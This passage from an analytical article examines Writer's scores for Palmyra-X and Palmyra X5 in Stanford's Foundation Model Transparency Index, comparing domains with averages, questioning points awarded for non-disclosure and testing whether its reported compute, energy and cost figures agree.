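| Meta | Llama 2 70B | Open | 60 |
| Stability AI | Stable Video Diffusion | Open | 58 |
| **Writer** | **Palmyra-X** | **Closed** | **56** |
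| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Open | 55 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | Closed | 51 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Closed | 49 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Closed | 47 |
| Amazon | Titan Text Express | Closed | 41 |
| Adept | Fuyu-8B | Open | 33 |

The points in Writer's transparency report add up to 56, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the same total. The scores for Aleph Alpha, Microsoft and Stability AI are inferred, as the only whole numbers that fit the averages, ranking and standard deviation that Bommasani and colleagues published.

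Writer's exact place means little. It finished one point ahead of Mistral and two behind Stability AI, and Stanford's two scorers had at first disagreed on about 15 indicators per developer. The domains are more informative:

| Domain | Writer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 20 of 32 (63%) | 46% |
| Model | 17 of 33 (52%) | 61% |
| Downstream | 19 of 35 (54%) | 65% |

Closed developers tended to disclose less than open developers about how they built their models, which the index calls upstream questions, and more about risks and mitigations. Writer reversed this pattern. It did well on the upstream questions, mainly because it earned 86% of the computing points, compared with an average of 51%. It also beat the average on data, with 50% against 34%, but scored slightly below average on data labour.

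Most of the points Writer lost in the model domain were for limitations, risks, mitigations and trustworthiness, but few of its competitors published results of risk evaluations either. Twelve of the 14 developers described risks, but only five reported an evaluation of unintentional harm, such as bias, and only four reported an evaluation of intentional harm, such as disinformation.

Writer's most unusual result was its score of 0 of 2 on user interface. The two indicators cover whether users learn that they are dealing with an AI system and whether they see disclaimers about its use. The average across all 14 developers was 93%, or 26 of 28 points, so the other 13 must all have earned both points. Writer's zero means that its answers did not satisfy the scorers, but its product may still have had such notices.

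### How much of the score was new?

About 31 of Writer's 56 points came from new disclosures. The average developer disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, but some of those disclosures earned no points, so they raised the average score by 14.2. Without the new information, Writer would have scored about 25 and the average developer about 44, putting Writer 19 points below the average instead of two.

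AI21 Labs, which also sells mainly to businesses, had a similar experience. Stanford gave it 25 points in 2023 after searching for public information, and 75 in 2024 after the company wrote its own report on the same model, answering the same questions. A large part of a score therefore depends on whether a company answers the questions itself.

### Was the comparison fair?

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that letting developers choose their own flagship models makes the comparison less reliable. Another weakness is that answers could earn full credit without agreeing with one another, as Writer's answers about computing did.

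The researchers also concede that asking business and consumer sellers the same questions limited their ability to reflect different ideas of transparency. In 2025, one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for enterprise-focused firms.

The scores give this view little support. In 2025 the top three companies all sold mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for the information, because a company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. Writer's second place is evidence that a company selling to businesses can answer most of the questions.

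A broader objection is that companies can use disclosure to look responsible without changing what they do, which critics call "transparency-washing". They can also learn to collect points without revealing much. Bommasani and colleagues discuss both criticisms and reply that transparency is not enough on its own, and that outside experts, auditors and affected communities have to use the information. This answer is reasonable but hard to apply to Palmyra-X, which few outsiders could test.

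### Why 56 and 72 are not comparable

For the 2025 edition, Stanford kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. It wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Stanford also made some indicators harder to satisfy. For example, a developer could earn a point in 2024 by describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

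The list of companies also changed in 2025. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 30% of the companies contacted that year agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Stanford wrote the initial reports for six companies that did not agree, including Anthropic and xAI.

IBM came first with 95, the highest score in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic was fourth with only 46, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. (Stanford's centre has a partnership with IBM, which the researchers disclose and say did not affect the scoring.)

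Writer's position is still impressive after allowing for these changes. Of the nine companies scored in both years, only Writer and IBM improved. Writing its own report explains part of Writer's lead over the average, but the seven companies that did so averaged 54, 18 points below Writer.

| Subdomain in 2025 | Writer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100% | 26% |
| Usage data | 100% | 25% |
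| Impact | 86% | 29% |
| Data acquisition | 58% | 31% |
| Data properties | 40% | 15% |
| Risks | 40% | 32% |
| Model mitigations | 40% | 37% |
| Model behaviour policy | 50% | 67% |

Writer's strengths and weaknesses in 2025 resembled those of 2024. It was far ahead on computing and close to the average on risks and mitigations. The main difference was in the downstream domain, where its score rose from 19 points to 30.

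### What Writer added

Some of the new information is specific and useful. According to the report that Stanford CRFM published on Palmyra X5, 82% of the training text was English, followed by Spanish at 5.3%, French at 3.9%, German at 2.1% and Arabic at 1.7%. A company planning to use the model in German can see that relatively little of the training text was in that language.

Writer also said it cleaned the data by removing near-duplicates, filtering out toxic and low-quality text, and using software to find and delete personal information. Human reviewers checked how much of that information the software caught.

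Writer listed 22 people on the team behind the model, including eight researchers and four analysts who handled testing and safety audits. It put the cost of building X5 at $7 million to $8 million, and IBM was the only other developer to disclose a cost.

About 40,000 people used Writer's platform each month, and businesses accounted for roughly 75% of usage. Writer described its five largest customers only by type, such as "a global beauty brand", but earned the point for naming its top enterprise users.

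The most important addition was a set of risk thresholds, meaning results that would make Writer delay or change a release:

- If a filter flagged more than 3% of test responses as toxic, Writer would block the release and test further.
- If the model scored below 75 on question-answering tests, Writer would delay the release and retrain it.
- If outputs differed by more than 15% across prompts about different identities, Writer would adjust the model.
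- If the model reproduced any memorised personal information in public tests, Writer would block the release and audit the training.

Writer did not publish these thresholds when it launched X5. It also did not publish X5's results on them, so readers cannot tell whether the model passed or by how much.

### What stayed closed

Writer disclosed less about its data sources than in 2024, when it listed six. For X5 it named no public datasets, no companies that licensed data to it and no web crawler. It also did not say how the data broke down by subject, so a bank could not tell how much of the text was about finance.

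Writer did not disclose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) or any statistics on enforcing its acceptable use policy. It did explain that, as part of enforcement, users can flag a response and a team reviews flagged responses within 30 days.

Writer reported no risk evaluation. Most of the 13 companies didn't publish one either, but four did, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

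Writer earned a point for disclosing who evaluated X5 before release. It named the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models operate software tools. This is a capability test, and in the next row the scorers wrote that its role in evaluating risk was unclear. Writer took its answer almost word for word from the sample answer on Stanford's form, with the evaluator's name changed, though the terms it describes may be accurate.

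### Points for having nothing to report

Writer earned some of its points by disclosing that it lacked a safeguard. It received all five points for downstream mitigations, two of them for stating that it did not mark the model's output as machine-generated and that it offered no documentation for responsible use. It earned another point elsewhere in the index for stating that it had no public bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

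Under the index's rules, a developer can earn a point for a clear "no" because it informs readers, but this makes the scores easy to misread. Writer earned a point for stating that it had no programme to give researchers access, yet Wan and colleagues list it among the five companies that offer researchers free credits to use their models.

The points for usage data are harder to justify. Writer received four of the five for questions on which it gave no information: which sales channels it had usage data for, how much customers used the model, what they used it for, and in which countries. The scorers awarded these points with the note "Company acknowledges no disclosure", but gave none for the system prompt or the enforcement statistics, where they wrote the same note.

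The 2025 rules allowed points for explaining that another party held the information, which may explain the difference. Three of Writer's four answers read "No disclosure to company", which could mean that customers and cloud providers do not give Writer the data. But Writer knew how many people used its own platform and what share of usage came from businesses, so it must have had some usage data. Without these four points, Writer would have scored 68 and still come second.

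Writer received its fifth usage point for its policy on keeping and deleting data. Writer answered that "the model" does not retain user data, but the scorers recorded that the company does not retain it. These claims differ because a company can keep logs of what customers submit even if the model is never trained on them.

### Contradictory answers

Writer gave contradictory answers about mitigations. It first described direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. It then said that it used reinforcement learning from human feedback to reduce risks. When asked how well the mitigations worked, Writer replied, "We do not mitigate risk in this way." The scorers noticed the contradiction and withheld the last point.

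They did not object to a similar problem in Writer's answers about labour. Writer described detailed instructions for the people who labelled its data, and training and feedback for those who ranked responses. In the next row it said it was unaware of labour practices because any such workers were employees of other companies, and it earned points for both answers. Writer may well not know what an outside firm pays its staff, but it could at least have named the firms or said where the people it trained worked.

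### Do the X5 computing figures agree?

Writer earned all nine computing points. Its figures were more complete than in 2024, and it showed how it had calculated several of them:

| Quantity | Writer's figure |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 456 billion, of which 50 billion are active for each token |
| Training text | About 4.08 trillion tokens |
| Computation, final training run | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| Computation, including experiments | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
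| Processor time | 340,000 GPU-hours |
| Energy | 140 MWh |
| Emissions | 55 tonnes of CO₂ |
| Water | 28,000 litres |

The GPU-hours match 512 processors running for four weeks, so Writer did not repeat the mismatch from its Palmyra-X report. The amount of computation also follows from the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token.

The two figures are hard to reconcile, however. Performing 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 340,000 GPU-hours requires each GPU to average 980 trillion operations per second. The top speed of an NVIDIA H100, the chip Writer named, is about 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers. The GPUs would have had to average 99% of that speed for a month.

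In another row, Writer described the cluster as a mixture of H100s and older A100s, which are about a third as fast. With A100s included, the run would have been impossible at 16 bits. Writer could have trained with 8-bit numbers, which would double an H100's top speed and make the figures plausible for a cluster of H100s alone, but it did not disclose the precision it used.

The energy figure is probably too low. Writer assumed 0.4 kW per processor, including the data centre's overhead, but based this on the A100. Meta's disclosure for Llama 4, which Wan and colleagues reproduce, gives 0.7 kW for an H100 alone. At that rate X5 would have used 238 MWh. The emissions and water figures would rise in proportion, because Writer calculated both from the energy figure.

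Writer reported that the finished model took 0.12 seconds to read 2,048 tokens and write 256, running at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. Multiplying the time by the speed gives enough operations for only about 600 of those 2,304 tokens. The figures could be consistent if the speed is for one of several processors, but Writer did not say how many it used.

### What did X5 cost?

Writer divided the cost into about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues treat the $6 million as the cost of the final training run. That would be almost $18 per GPU-hour, several times the normal price of renting an H100.

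Writer's press release for X5 had given a GPU cost of about $1 million, or roughly $3 an hour for 340,000 GPU-hours, which is an ordinary price. The most likely explanation is that the press release counted only the final run, while the $6 million covered all the computing, including experiments.

But $6 million is too little for the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs that Writer reported in total. H100s running constantly at their top 16-bit speed would need 8.4 million GPU-hours for that, so Writer would have had to pay about $0.71 per GPU-hour. Either the reported compute is too high or the reported cost leaves something out, such as computing that Writer got free or at a discount.

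The total is also three times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Writer says all its models are below the threshold. This could still be correct, because the threshold applies to the computation used to train the model itself, and Writer's total also includes trials on smaller models and abandoned runs.

### Disclosure under European law

Writer told Stanford that it had joined the AI Pact in autumn 2024. The pact is a voluntary EU scheme for companies preparing to follow the AI Act. Writer later signed the EU's code of practice. Companies that signed all or part of the code scored 11 points higher on average than those that did not. The code probably did not cause the difference, because the EU published it midway through the 2025 scoring, after Writer and the other companies had prepared their reports.

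The AI Act may have more effect on later reports, because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data whether or not they signed the code. Stanford designed its 2025 data questions to match the EU's template for that summary, so a completed template for a Writer model could supply answers to some of the questions that Writer left blank for X5, such as which public datasets it used.
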